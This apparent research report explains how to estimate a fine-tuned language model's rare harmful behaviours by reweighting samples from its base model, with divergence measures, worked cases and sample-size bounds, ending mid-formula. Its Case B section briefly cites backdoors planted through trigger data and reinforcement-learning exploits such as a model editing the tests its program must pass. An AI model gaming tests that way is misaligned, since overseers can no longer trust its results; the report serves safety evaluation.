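# Estimating a Fine-Tuned Model's Rare Behaviours from Samples of Its Base Model

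## What is being estimated, and why counting is expensive

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually samples one according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Developers first train a base model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it (train it further on selected examples or ratings) to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Fine-tuning makes unwanted answers less likely but seldom eliminates them, so developers need to know how often they still occur before they release the model.

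Very rare behaviours matter because deployed models answer so many messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at which a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur thousands of times daily. Ordinary safety tests can easily miss such behaviour because they look at only one or a few answers per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when tested on its single most-likely answer to each, and with 74.0% at least once when 10,000 answers to each were sampled.

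Drawing 10,000 answers per prompt already takes a lot of compute, and for many behaviours 10,000 is far too few. An alternative is to sample from another model in which the behaviour is more common, then correct each sample for the difference between the two models. The base model is an obvious candidate, since the developer already has it and it has not learned to refuse.

### Models, events and judges

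Here, p is the tuned model, whose behaviour the developer wants to measure, and q is the reference model, which supplies the samples. The reference model may be the original base model, a less safe variant of the tuned model, or a model built for the purpose. For a prompt x, p(y) is the probability that the tuned model answers with the complete output y. This probability depends on the model's weights, the system prompt and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the draws are), so changing any of them gives a different p.

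The names vary between fields. Rare-event researchers call q the "proposal". Reinforcement learning researchers call the problem "off-policy evaluation", p the "target policy" and q the "behaviour policy". *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses "base model" for the model under test, which is the tuned model p in this report.

The event is the set of outputs that pass a fixed yes/no test for the behaviour. The judge (a classifier, another language model or a person) applies the test to each output. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge answers yes and 0 otherwise. The event rate μ is the probability that an output drawn from p has h(y) = 1.

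The details of the test are part of the event's definition. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 0.75. A cutoff of 0.5 would have counted more answers as harmful and given a higher rate. The judge's mistakes also affect μ, and they matter more as the event gets rarer. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and the true rate is one in 100,000, about ten of every eleven flagged answers will be false alarms.

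### Two sources of rarity

An event can be rare because of chance in the model's sampling. Yang and colleagues fix the prompt and ask how often the model's random draws lead to a failure, such as an agent issuing a combination of commands that deletes important data. The prompt may be ordinary, and nearly every run from it may end without a failure.

A behaviour can also be rare because few prompts trigger it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied this version of the problem in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. In that paper, the model always outputs its most likely next token, so the only randomness is in the inputs, which are drawn from a specified distribution. Parulekar and Liu (2026) use the same setting in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

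In deployment, both sources contribute to the overall rate, which is the average of the per-prompt rates over the prompts that users send. An average of 10⁻⁵ could mean that every prompt fails once in 100,000 tries, or that one prompt in 100,000 fails every time. In the second case, repeatedly sampling the other prompts would never reveal the problem. Reweighting uses the same algebra for prompts and outputs, but μ below refers to a single fixed prompt unless a distribution of prompts is named.

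### What plain sampling costs

Plain sampling means drawing n outputs from the tuned model, counting the events and dividing by n. The estimate is right on average. Its variance is μ(1 − μ)/n, so its standard error as a fraction of μ is

√((1 − μ)/(nμ)) ≈ 1/√(nμ).

The expected number of events is nμ, so the accuracy depends on how many events turn up, however many outputs that takes. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 events. At μ = 10⁻⁵ that means ten million outputs, each of which someone or something has to judge. At μ = 10⁻⁹ it means about 10¹¹, as Yang and colleagues calculate. Liu and colleagues give a lower figure for 10⁻⁵, on the order of a million outputs, but they require only a sufficient number of events. A million outputs would contain about ten events, which gives a relative error of roughly 30%.

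If the sample is too small, plain sampling gives an estimate that is far too low or far too high. Suppose μ is 10⁻⁵ and the developer draws 10,000 outputs. About nine times in ten, there will be no events and the estimate will be zero. Otherwise, the estimate will be at least 10⁻⁴, or ten times the true value. Parulekar and Liu point out that an underestimate can lead a developer to miss a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms or misdirects auditing effort.

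An estimate of zero still gives an upper limit on the true rate. If the true rate were u, the chance of seeing no events in n independent outputs would be (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for u gives the largest rate compatible with seeing no events, at 95% confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact limit for any error level α, 1 − α^(1/n). For α = 0.05 and large n, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "3/n" rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and credited it to Hanley.

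For 10,000 clean outputs, the upper bound is 0.0003. A rate at that bound across all of ChatGPT's traffic would produce about 750,000 events a day. By the same rule, a developer needs three million outputs without a single event to show at 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a million. A model whose true rate is one in ten million would still fail this test about a quarter of the time, because at least one event would appear by chance.

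| Event rate μ | Outputs for one expected event | Outputs for 10% relative error | Clean outputs for a 95% upper bound of μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 10 million | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10 million | 1 billion | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 100 billion | 3 billion |

### Reweighting samples from another model

The event rate is a sum over all possible outputs, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves it unchanged:

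μ = Σ p(y) h(y)

= Σ q(y) [p(y)/q(y)] h(y).

The second line is an average over outputs drawn from q. The ratio w(y) = p(y)/q(y) is the importance weight, and the method is called importance sampling. The developer draws n outputs from the reference model, has the judge mark the events, adds up the weights of the events and divides by n. The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every event that p can.

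A toy case with three possible outputs shows the mechanics.

| Output | p | q | Weight p/q | Event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9990 | 0.80 | 1.249 | No |
| Vague harmful answer | 0.0008 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Detailed harmful answer | 0.0002 | 0.16 | 0.00125 | Yes |

The true event rate is 0.0008 + 0.0002 = 0.001. A thousand draws from q would contain, on average, 40 vague harmful answers and 160 detailed ones. Counting them directly would give q's rate of 20%, which is 200 times the rate for p. Weighting them gives (40 × 0.02 + 160 × 0.00125)/1,000 = 0.001.

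Now suppose the reference model never gives the vague answer and puts all of its 0.20 on the detailed one. The weight of the detailed answer becomes 0.001 and the estimate settles at 0.0002, a fifth of the true value. More samples would not help, because none of them would contain the vague answer.

### Two measures of distance between the models

How well reweighting works depends on how far apart p and q are, and two measures of this recur in the literature. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over outputs of one model, of the logarithm of the probability ratio:

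KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)].

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and its value depends on the order of the two models. In the toy case, KL(p‖q) is 0.22 nats because p nearly always refuses and q usually does too. KL(q‖p) is 1.05 nats because a fifth of q's outputs are ones that p hardly ever produces.

The chi-square divergence is the variance of the weights over outputs of q:

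χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(y) [w(y) − 1]².

The 1 appears because the weights always average to 1 under q. Squaring gives the largest weights much more influence here than they have in the KL divergence, where the logarithm damps them. In the toy case the chi-square divergence is 0.25.

That low figure mostly reflects the refusals, which contribute nothing to the estimate. What counts for a rare event is how the two models compare within the event. Let r be the reference model's own event rate, and let χ²ₑ be the chi-square divergence between the two models when both are restricted to event outputs. Yang and colleagues show that the squared relative error of the reweighted estimate is

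(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²ₑ/r].

The first term reflects how rarely the event appears in the samples, and the second reflects the events' unequal weights. In the toy case, r is 0.2, and χ²ₑ is 2.25 because the tuned model's harmful answers are mostly vague and the reference model's are mostly detailed. The bracket comes to 4 + 11.25 = 15.25, so a 10% relative error takes about 1,500 samples. If q had kept p's proportions of vague and detailed answers, 400 would be enough. Plain sampling is the special case in which q and p are the same model. The second term is then zero, but r is only 0.001, so the same error takes about 100,000 samples. A reference model therefore needs to produce the event more often than the tuned model does, but in similar forms and proportions.

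### When another model's samples are worth using

The simplest reason, as in the toy case, is that the event is much more common under q. The advantage over plain sampling also grows as the event gets rarer. Angell and colleagues observed this when they compared sycophancy with hallucination, which was more frequent.

Labelled samples may also already exist. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) describe a common situation in which people have rated an earlier model's answers and the developer has since moved to a newer one. Reweighting is a way to reuse those ratings.

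Labelling answers may also cost more than generating them. Off-policy evaluation traditionally assumes that nobody can run the target policy. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, observe that language models differ because generating an answer is cheap and having an expert grade it is expensive. For a rare event this favours using a reference model, since with plain sampling nearly all the labels go to harmless answers. However, Landesberg and Narayan advise generating fresh answers from the new model and scoring them with a cheap calibrated judge, unless the two models are nearly identical or the outputs are short. They were measuring average quality, for which a few thousand fresh answers are plenty. The same number would usually contain no examples of a one-in-a-million event, so their advice applies only to behaviours common enough to appear in a sample of that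 size.

Finally, running the tuned model in its real setting may be unsafe, for example if it is an agent that can spend money or delete files. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) estimates an agent's performance from the logged runs of other models, without running the agent in the real environment. It trains a simulator on the logs and does not use weights. This reason does not apply if the only danger is what people might do with a text, because a developer can generate the text in private.

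Other methods sample only from the tuned model and still improve on counting. Liu and colleagues pause generation at intervals, group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in the event, and generate more continuations from the likelier groups. They assign each partial answer a share of the total probability, which keeps the final estimate right on average even if the grouping is poor.

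Counting is better when the tuned model takes little compute to sample and the event is not very rare. It needs no access to probabilities and no second model, and its error bars are simple. Yang and colleagues give a rough idea of how rare an event must be before reweighting takes less compute. They trained a separate reference model for each event on GPT-2 Small, a model of about 120 million parameters, and required estimates within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time. For three given words appearing in order within ten tokens, an event with a rate of about 10⁻⁴, reweighting took 256 samples and counting took 29,000. But once they included training the reference model, counting took less than half the compute of reweighting. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, reweighting took slightly less compute than counting, and at about 10⁻⁶ it took a thirty-fifth as much.

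The crossing point would shift with model size, output length and the price of a label. Using an existing base model adds no training cost, which favours reweighting at higher rates than these. But that model was not trained to produce the event in the way the tuned model does.

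## Deciding whether the base model covers the behaviour

Before computing any weights, a developer can learn a lot about whether an existing base model is suitable by checking the sampling settings, counting events in the base model's output, and considering what the fine-tuning taught.

### What the reference model must be able to produce

As the toy case showed, reweighting cannot recover an event output that q never produces. The textbook chapter *Importance sampling* gives the exact requirement, called the support condition: h(y)p(y) must be 0 wherever q(y) = 0. The distribution q may therefore give zero probability to any output outside the event. The chapter's example estimates the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, which is about 3 in 100,000, using a sampling distribution with no probability below 4. The variance of the estimate is more than a thousand times lower than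 with plain sampling.

Angell and colleagues use a stricter condition, under which q must be able to produce every output that p can, harmful or not. The difference matters for estimates that divide by the sum of the weights, because harmless outputs make up most of that sum.

In principle, language models meet both conditions. The last step of the network, the softmax, turns scores into token probabilities that are all above zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite output the generation rules allow therefore has a positive probability.

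Common sampling settings remove this guarantee. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.95 (this "p" is unrelated to the model p). At each step, both methods set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the base model starts 96% of its answers to some request with "I" and 3% with "Sure", while the tuned model's few harmful answers all start with "Sure". With top-p at 0.95, the base model starts every answer with "I", so the estimate is zero however many samples the developer draws.

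Reweighting the base model's samples cannot make up for outputs that its sampling excludes. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) shows that, when sampling is truncated during reinforcement learning, the exact ratio between the full and truncated distributions is the same for every kept token. Applying that ratio therefore rescales the kept tokens but does not recover the missing ones.

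Wang and colleagues also describe a software default that can corrupt the weights. vLLM, a program for running language models, returns log-probabilities from before truncation unless the user changes the setting. A developer who takes these as q's probabilities divides by too small a number wherever truncation removed tokens. At a top-p of 0.95, the error is at most a factor of 1/0.95 per token, but over 200 tokens it can make a weight up to 28,000 times too large.

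*Stale but Stable* (2026) gives two remedies from reinforcement learning. One is to apply the sampler's token mask to the other model, so that both choose from the same tokens. This works for training, but in a measurement it replaces p with a truncated version that may have a different event rate. The other remedy, which is safer for measurement, is to turn truncation off, with the temperature and top-p both at 1 and no top-k limit. A different temperature would not break the support condition, since every token keeps some probability, but the developer must then compute q at that temperature. The tuned model can still run with truncation if the developer deploys it that way, because outputs that p cannot produce get a weight of zero.

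A cap on output length can cause the same problem as truncation. If the reference model's answers stop at 500 tokens, they contain no failures that begin later.

Meeting the support condition is also far from enough. An output with probability 10⁻¹² under q meets it but will almost certainly never appear in practice. Wu and colleagues distinguish between nominal support and practical access. An output with probability s appears at least once in n samples with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, so outputs much rarer than 1/n usually don't appear.

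### How much overlap the estimate needs

The error formula from Yang and colleagues, used above for the toy case, shows how much probability q has to give the event and how it should be spread. Each sample contributes w(y)h(y), which averages μ. The variance of one contribution is the average of its square minus μ²:

Var = Σ q(y) w(y)² h(y) − μ².

Let pₑ(y) = p(y)/μ and qₑ(y) = q(y)/r be the two models' distributions over event outputs alone, where r is q's event rate. The weight of an event output is then

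w(y) = (μ/r) × [pₑ(y)/qₑ(y)].

The factor μ/r is the same for every event output. The factor in brackets is large for outputs that make up a bigger share of p's events than of q's. By the definition of the chi-square divergence, its square averages 1 + χ²ₑ over qₑ. Since a fraction r of the samples are events, the sum in the variance equals

r × (μ/r)² × (1 + χ²ₑ) = μ²(1 + χ²ₑ)/r.

Subtracting μ², then dividing by μ² and by the number of samples, gives

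relative variance = (1/n) × [(1 + χ²ₑ)/r − 1]

= (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²ₑ/r].

For plain sampling the relative variance is (1/n) × [1/μ − 1]. Comparing the two shows that reweighting needs fewer samples than counting exactly when

r/μ > 1 + χ²ₑ.

So the reference model has to produce the event more than 1 + χ²ₑ times as often as the tuned model. In the toy case, r/μ was 200 and 1 + χ²ₑ was 3.25, so the condition held by a wide margin. The formula also means that the roughly nr events in n samples are about as informative as nr/(1 + χ²ₑ) equally weighted events.

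Only event outputs enter the formula, so the estimate would be no worse if the base model rambled where the tuned model politely refuses, even though this would make the overall chi-square divergence enormous. This holds only for the unnormalised estimate, which divides by n. If we divide by the sum of the weights instead, the harmless outputs also affect the estimate.

### Case A: a behaviour that tuning suppressed

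Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 2% of the time, and safety training has reduced this rate to one in 100,000. The developer draws 10,000 outputs from the base model, and about 200 of them are harmful.

If the tuned model's harmful answers come in the same forms and proportions as the base model's, χ²ₑ is 0 and every event has a weight of μ/r = 0.0005. The relative error is √(49/10,000), or 7%. Plain sampling would need about 20 million outputs from the tuned model to reach the same error.

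Now suppose safety training also changed what the harmful answers look like. Half of the tuned model's harmful answers now take a form found in only one in 400 of the base model's, such as a refusal that turns into compliance halfway through. This makes χ²ₑ about 100 and raises the relative error to 71%.

The 200 events contain on average only 0.5 answers of the unusual form. In about 60% of runs there are none, and the estimate is half the true rate. In about 30% there is one, with a weight of 0.1, and the estimate is one and a half times the true rate. In the other 9% the estimate is at least two and a half times the true rate. The most likely result is therefore an underestimate, and the 200 events behind it have nearly equal weights and give no sign that the unusual form is missing.

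Plain sampling would still need about 200,000 outputs to reach an error of 71% here, 20 times as many as reweighting needs. But getting reweighting's error back down to 7% would take about a million outputs from the base model.

### Case B: a behaviour that tuning added

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to do something that its base model almost never does. One example is a backdoor, where someone plants training data that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Another is an exploit learned in reinforcement learning, such as editing the tests that a program is supposed to pass. The tuned model might show such a behaviour once in 1,000 outputs, and the base model once in ten million.

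A run of ten thousand outputs from the base model contains 0.001 events on average. In 99.9% of runs, no events occur and the estimate is 0. Nearly all the other runs contain one event with a weight of about 10,000, which makes the estimate about 1 and would mean the tuned model misbehaves every time. The estimates average to the correct 0.001 over many runs, but no single run gives an estimate close to that.

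10,000 outputs from the tuned model would contain about ten events, giving a relative error of 32%. Reaching the same error with the base model would take about 100 million outputs.

A run without events also gives no warning, because every term in the average is zero and so is the estimated standard error. The 3/n rule puts an upper limit of 0.0003 on the base model's rate, but this does not limit the tuned model's rate unless the developer knows a ceiling on the weights.

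| | Case A, forms match | Case A, χ²ₑ = 100 | Case B, forms match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate of the tuned model, μ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
| Event rate of the base model, r | 0.02 | 0.02 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Expected events in 10,000 base-model outputs | 200 | 200 | 0.001 |
| Relative error after reweighting them | 7% | 71% | 3,160% |
| Relative error from counting in 10,000 tuned-model outputs | 316% | 316% | 32% |

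Average measures of distance would not reveal the problem in Case B. If the two models agree on everything except how often the event occurs, KL(p‖q) is only 0.008 nats, compared with 0.22 nats in the toy case, where reweighting worked well.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed measure called the coverage profile. Applied to p and q, it is the share of p's outputs whose weight is at least some number M. The paper shows that this share is at most KL(p‖q)/ln(M/e). With M = 10,000 and a KL divergence of 0.008 nats, at most 0.1% of the tuned model's outputs can have weights that high. This does not rule out Case B, where the event is exactly that 0.1%. For an event with a rate of 10⁻⁵, the bound would rule out the same problem only if the KL divergence were below 0.0001 nats, and a fine-tuned model is unlikely to be that close to its base.

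### Telling the two cases apart

Safety training mostly produces Case A, since it teaches the model to avoid things the base model does. The tuned model often still shows the behaviour at a low rate. Angell and colleagues sampled five safety-tuned models 10,000 times per request, and the share of requests with at least one harmful answer ranged from 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B.

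It is less clear what happens when training rewards new skills. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to math or coding problems and rewards the correct ones. Researchers compare models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Many papers, including *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), call this "coverage".

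*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews a prominent view that this training mainly makes the base model's rare successes more frequent. Tuned models do better with a few attempts, but their base models often catch up with many. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) goes further and argues that ordinary training of this kind can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model already contains.

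Wu and colleagues compared which questions each model could solve, allowing up to thousands of attempts per question. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ProRL-1.5B-v2 and its starting model both solved 2,388 questions. The starting model alone solved another 175, and the tuned model alone solved another 48. In every other comparison they made, the starting model also solved more questions that the tuned model missed than the reverse.

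Tuning has suppressed correct solutions to the 175 questions, but samples from the starting model still contain some. Reweighting those samples might give a success rate for the tuned model when counting successes in its own samples could not. For the 48 questions, the starting model's samples contain no successes, so the estimate would be zero.

Most behaviours that training strengthens fall between Cases A and B, because the base model produces them, but less often. On a hard graph-colouring task, the starting model succeeded in 12% of single attempts and a tuned one in 96%. Even if the two models' solutions matched perfectly, reweighting would need about 176 times as many samples as counting to be equally precise. A developer who wants the rate of a behaviour that training strengthened should therefore sample the tuned model.

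Some training adds behaviour that is hard to find in the base model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model very rarely solves, training on mathematics raised coverage, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%. Coverage more often fell, especially in mathematics, and adding code to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a set of programming problems. The paper concludes that single-attempt scores do not predict whether coverage will rise or fall.

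This is hard to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning can only work with what the base model contains, unless "contains" includes outputs too rare for anyone to sample. Reinforcement learning strengthens only outputs that the model produces during training. But each round starts from the model produced by the previous round, so a series of small steps can make a behaviour common even if the base model would almost never have shown it. Training on text from other sources does not have this restriction. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* names distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, as a way to expand coverage.

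A good pass@k score would not be enough to show that the base model covers the behaviour. *Primitives and Paths* treats the score as only a proxy for what a model can do. A problem counts as solved after one success in k attempts, whereas reweighting requires q to produce the event in all the main forms it takes under p, in roughly the right proportions. The score therefore provides evidence about r but almost no evidence about χ²ₑ.

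Poor coverage is hardest to detect when the base model produces some of the tuned model's failures but not others. Suppose the tuned model fails once in 100,000 outputs, and nine in ten of those failures come from a backdoor that the base model lacks. The rest are ordinary harmful compliance, which the base model shows in 2% of its outputs, in the same forms as the tuned model. With 10,000 base-model outputs, nearly every run would give an estimate close to one in a million, a tenth of the true rate, with an apparent error of 7%.

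The simplest check is to count events in the reference model's output, separately for each prompt that matters. If there are none, the developer cannot answer the question from these samples. If there are plenty, the developer can take known failures of the tuned model, from incident reports or earlier tests, and compute their probability under both models. A known failure with a weight far above the typical μ/r belongs to a form that q covers badly. Wu and colleagues similarly took written solutions from two other models and compared how probable they were before and after training. Training had made the solutions more probable on questions that only the tuned model had solved, and less probable on questions that only the starting model had solved.

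This check can reveal poor coverage but cannot confirm good coverage, because it includes only failures that someone has already found. Yang and colleagues likewise note that the weights in a sample do not rule out an unseen form of the event with a very large weight. It therefore also helps to know whether the fine-tuning data came from another model, whether outsiders could have tampered with it, and what behaviour the rewards could have encouraged by accident.

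### Tunings that limit the weights

Some tuning methods limit how much more likely an output can become. In best-of-N selection, for example, the system draws N outputs from the reference model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. It can return an output y only if y is among the N draws, which has probability at most N·q(y), so the weight p(y)/q(y) is never more than N.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution, assuming that no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from q scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then

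p(y) = F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ.

The first term is the probability that all N draws score no higher than y, and the second is the probability that they all score lower. Since F(y) − F⁻(y) = q(y), factoring the difference gives the weight:

w(y) = F(y)ᴺ⁻¹ + F(y)ᴺ⁻² F⁻(y) + … + F⁻(y)ᴺ⁻¹.

Each of the N terms is at most 1, which gives the same ceiling of N. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* because it depends only on how an output's score ranks among draws from q, so their estimators do not need the model's probabilities.

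The ceiling rules out Case B for any ordinary N. If an event has a rate of 10⁻⁷ in the base model, N = 16 can raise that rate to at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Raising it to 10⁻³ would take at least 10,000 draws per answer.

However, best-of-N can easily produce Case A. Suppose 2% of the base model's outputs are harmful and the scorer ranks all of them below every harmless one. With N = 3, the system returns a harmful answer only when all three draws are harmful, which has probability 0.02³, or 8 × 10⁻⁶. If no single output is very likely, the worst-ranked harmful answers become rarer relative to other harmful answers, giving 1 + χ²ₑ = N²/(2N − 1) = 1.8. Ten thousand base-model outputs would then give a relative error of about 9%. The same expression is an upper limit on 1 + χ² over all outputs, according to a bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*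 (2024).

An upper bound on the weights limits how much a poor match can raise the variance, but it does not ensure a good match. The average of wh is μ, so if no weight exceeds W, the average of w²h is at most Wμ. The relative variance is then at most (W/μ − 1)/n, so in the worst case reweighting needs about W times as many samples as counting.

Training with a KL penalty has a similar ceiling in theory. The developer gives each output a reward R(y) and trains the model to maximise its average reward minus β times KL(p‖q), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Beirami and colleagues give the exact optimum:

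p(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/β)/Z,

where Z is the average of exp(R/β) under q and makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula back to statistical physics and control theory and notes that Z must be finite, as it always is when rewards have an upper limit. Since Z is at least exp(R_min/β), no weight can exceed

exp((R_max − R_min)/β).

If every event output earns the same reward, they all have the same weight, so χ²ₑ is 0. A model at the exact optimum would match Case A perfectly if the reward for every harmful answer were lower by the same amount, about 7.6β.

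But the ceiling rises quickly as the penalty weakens. With rewards between 0 and 1, the ceiling is 2.7 for β = 1, about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and about 500 million for β = 0.05. A ceiling of 22,000 is high enough for Case B. If an exploit earned a reward of 1 and everything else earned 0, the optimum at β = 0.1 would raise the exploit's rate from 10⁻⁷ to 0.002.

A trained network can exceed the ceiling, because training only approximates the optimum. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a model differs from the optimum by a probability of only ε but has an infinite KL divergence from its reference model, because it places that ε on an output to which the reference model gives zero probability. Softmax models avoid exact zeros, but training can easily leave a milder version of this error uncorrected. The jump from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ in Case B adds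 only 0.008 nats to the KL divergence. At β = 0.1, the resulting penalty is less than 0.001 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, so it does very little to correct the jump during training.

Developers may also omit the penalty or change the reference model it uses. Wang and colleagues trained their models without the penalty. ProRL kept it but periodically replaced the reference model with a newer version of the model being trained. Each replacement resets the distance that the penalty measures, so after several of them the final model can be much further from the original base than the limit for a single reference model would permit.

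Truncated sampling during training can also raise the weights in another way. Tokens that the sampler excludes never appear in the training outputs, so they receive no direct reward or penalty. Wang and colleagues found that when the long answers in a batch tend to fail, the update lowers the probability of the sampled tokens on balance and shifts that probability to the excluded tokens. In runs of 100 steps on a 2-billion-parameter model, this led to a runaway rise in randomness that did not occur without truncation. A model trained this way can become more likely to produce outputs that are rare under its base model, even though no reward favoured them.

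## Why the weights become heavy-tailed, and what that costs

In the examples so far, harmful answers came in two or three forms, and every answer of the same form had the same weight. In practice, each exact text has its own weight. Two models can comply with a request equally often and with the same level of detail but still produce different wording, and every difference in wording changes the weight.

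### A product over tokens

A model's probability for a complete output is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn, so the weight is a product as well:

w(y) = [p(y₁)/q(y₁)] × [p(y₂|y₁)/q(y₂|y₁)] × [p(y₃|y₁y₂)/q(y₃|y₁y₂)] × …

If every token of a 200-token answer is 5% more likely under the tuned model, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, while if every token is 5% less likely, the weight is 0.000035. Yang and colleagues also note that modest discrepancies at each step of a long output can make the weights extremely variable.

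Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Similarly, the KL divergence between two models' complete responses is the expected sum of the per-token divergences along a response sampled from p, including the token that ends it (*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, 2026).

*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a simple model of how this sum behaves. Suppose that, for tokens drawn from q, the log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². Each ratio has to average 1 under q, which forces the average log-ratio to be −σ²/2. After t tokens the log of the weight is normal with mean −tσ²/2 and variance tσ². The weight itself then has a log-normal distribution, with variance

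exp(tσ²) − 1.

If σ² = 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.05 nats per token. Over 200 tokens the divergence is 10 nats, and the log-weight has a variance of 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. The weights still average 1, but the median weight is exp(−10), or about 0.000045, and only 1.3% of samples have a weight above 1.

The chi-square divergence in this example is exp(20) − 1, or about 485 million. When the number of samples n is very large, the effective sample size is close to n/(1 + χ²), which here is n × exp(−20), or about 2 effective samples for every billion drawn.

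| Tokens | KL divergence (nats) | Standard deviation of log-weight | exp(KL) | 1 + χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 12 | 150 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.2 | 150 | 22,000 |
| 200 | 10 | 4.5 | 22,000 | 485 million |
| 500 | 25 | 7.1 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10²¹ |

Real log-ratios are neither independent nor normal, so the last column in particular is only a guide. It depends on the far tail of the distribution, where the normal approximation is least reliable.

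### Two estimates of the sample size

*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proved that the number of samples needed is roughly exp(KL(p‖q)). More exactly, let L be this divergence and s the typical spread of the log-weight among outputs of p. Then exp(L + O(s)) samples are enough for the estimate to be close to the truth with high probability, and exp(L − O(s)) samples are too few for at least some quantities. The worst case is the average of the weights themselves, which should be 1.

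A typical output of p has a log-weight of about L, so q produces such outputs exp(L) times less often than p does. The developer needs about exp(L) draws from q to get one.

For the 200-token example, this gives about 22,000 samples. The variance formula gives a relative error of √(χ²/n) for the average weight, so reducing that error to 100% takes 485 million samples, and reducing it to 10% takes 48 billion.

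The two numbers differ because the variance averages squared errors over all runs, including very rare ones in which one huge weight makes the estimate thousands of times too high, while the KL criterion concerns the error in most runs. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, argues that a small mean squared error is sufficient for success but not necessary, since the mean squared error can be infinite even when the error is small with overwhelming probability. The paper also shows that with fewer than about exp(KL) samples, there is at least an even chance that either the average weight is too high or the sample gives a wrong value for the average log-weight under p. With fewer than about χ² samples, the same holds for the average weight under p, which is far more volatile than the average log-weight, and both are much more volatile than a yes/no event.

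*Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) compares the two criteria for rare events. The KL figure is never more than 1 + χ², but it can be smaller by any amount. In one of the paper's examples, p is a standard normal, q is a normal with half the variance, and the event is exceeding a threshold. The estimate then has infinite variance, even though the KL divergence is finite.

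However, 22,000 is not a safe sample size for the 200-token example. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a cut-off that is sharp on a logarithmic scale when s is small compared with L. Here L is 10 and s is 4.5, so the range within one s either side of L runs from about 250 samples to 1.9 million. At 20,000 tokens, L would be 1,000 and s only 45, so the cut-off would be sharp, but nobody could draw the number of samples required.

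Under the log-normal model, we can calculate what a sample of each size leaves out. For each size, the table gives the share of the true average that comes from the outputs with the largest weights, counting just enough of these outputs that a sample should contain one of them on average.

| Samples from q | Share carried by the heaviest outputs, expected once in the sample |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 77% |
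| 22,000 | 71% |
| 1 million | 39% |
| 100 million | 13% |
| 485 million | 8% |

Even with 22,000 samples, most of the estimate depends on whether one particular kind of output happens to appear. In this example, the variance criterion is closer to what a developer would need.

The theorem's own guarantee is also loose. For n = exp(L + t), the bound on the average error of the mean weight is

exp(−t/4) + 2√P(ln w > L + t/2),

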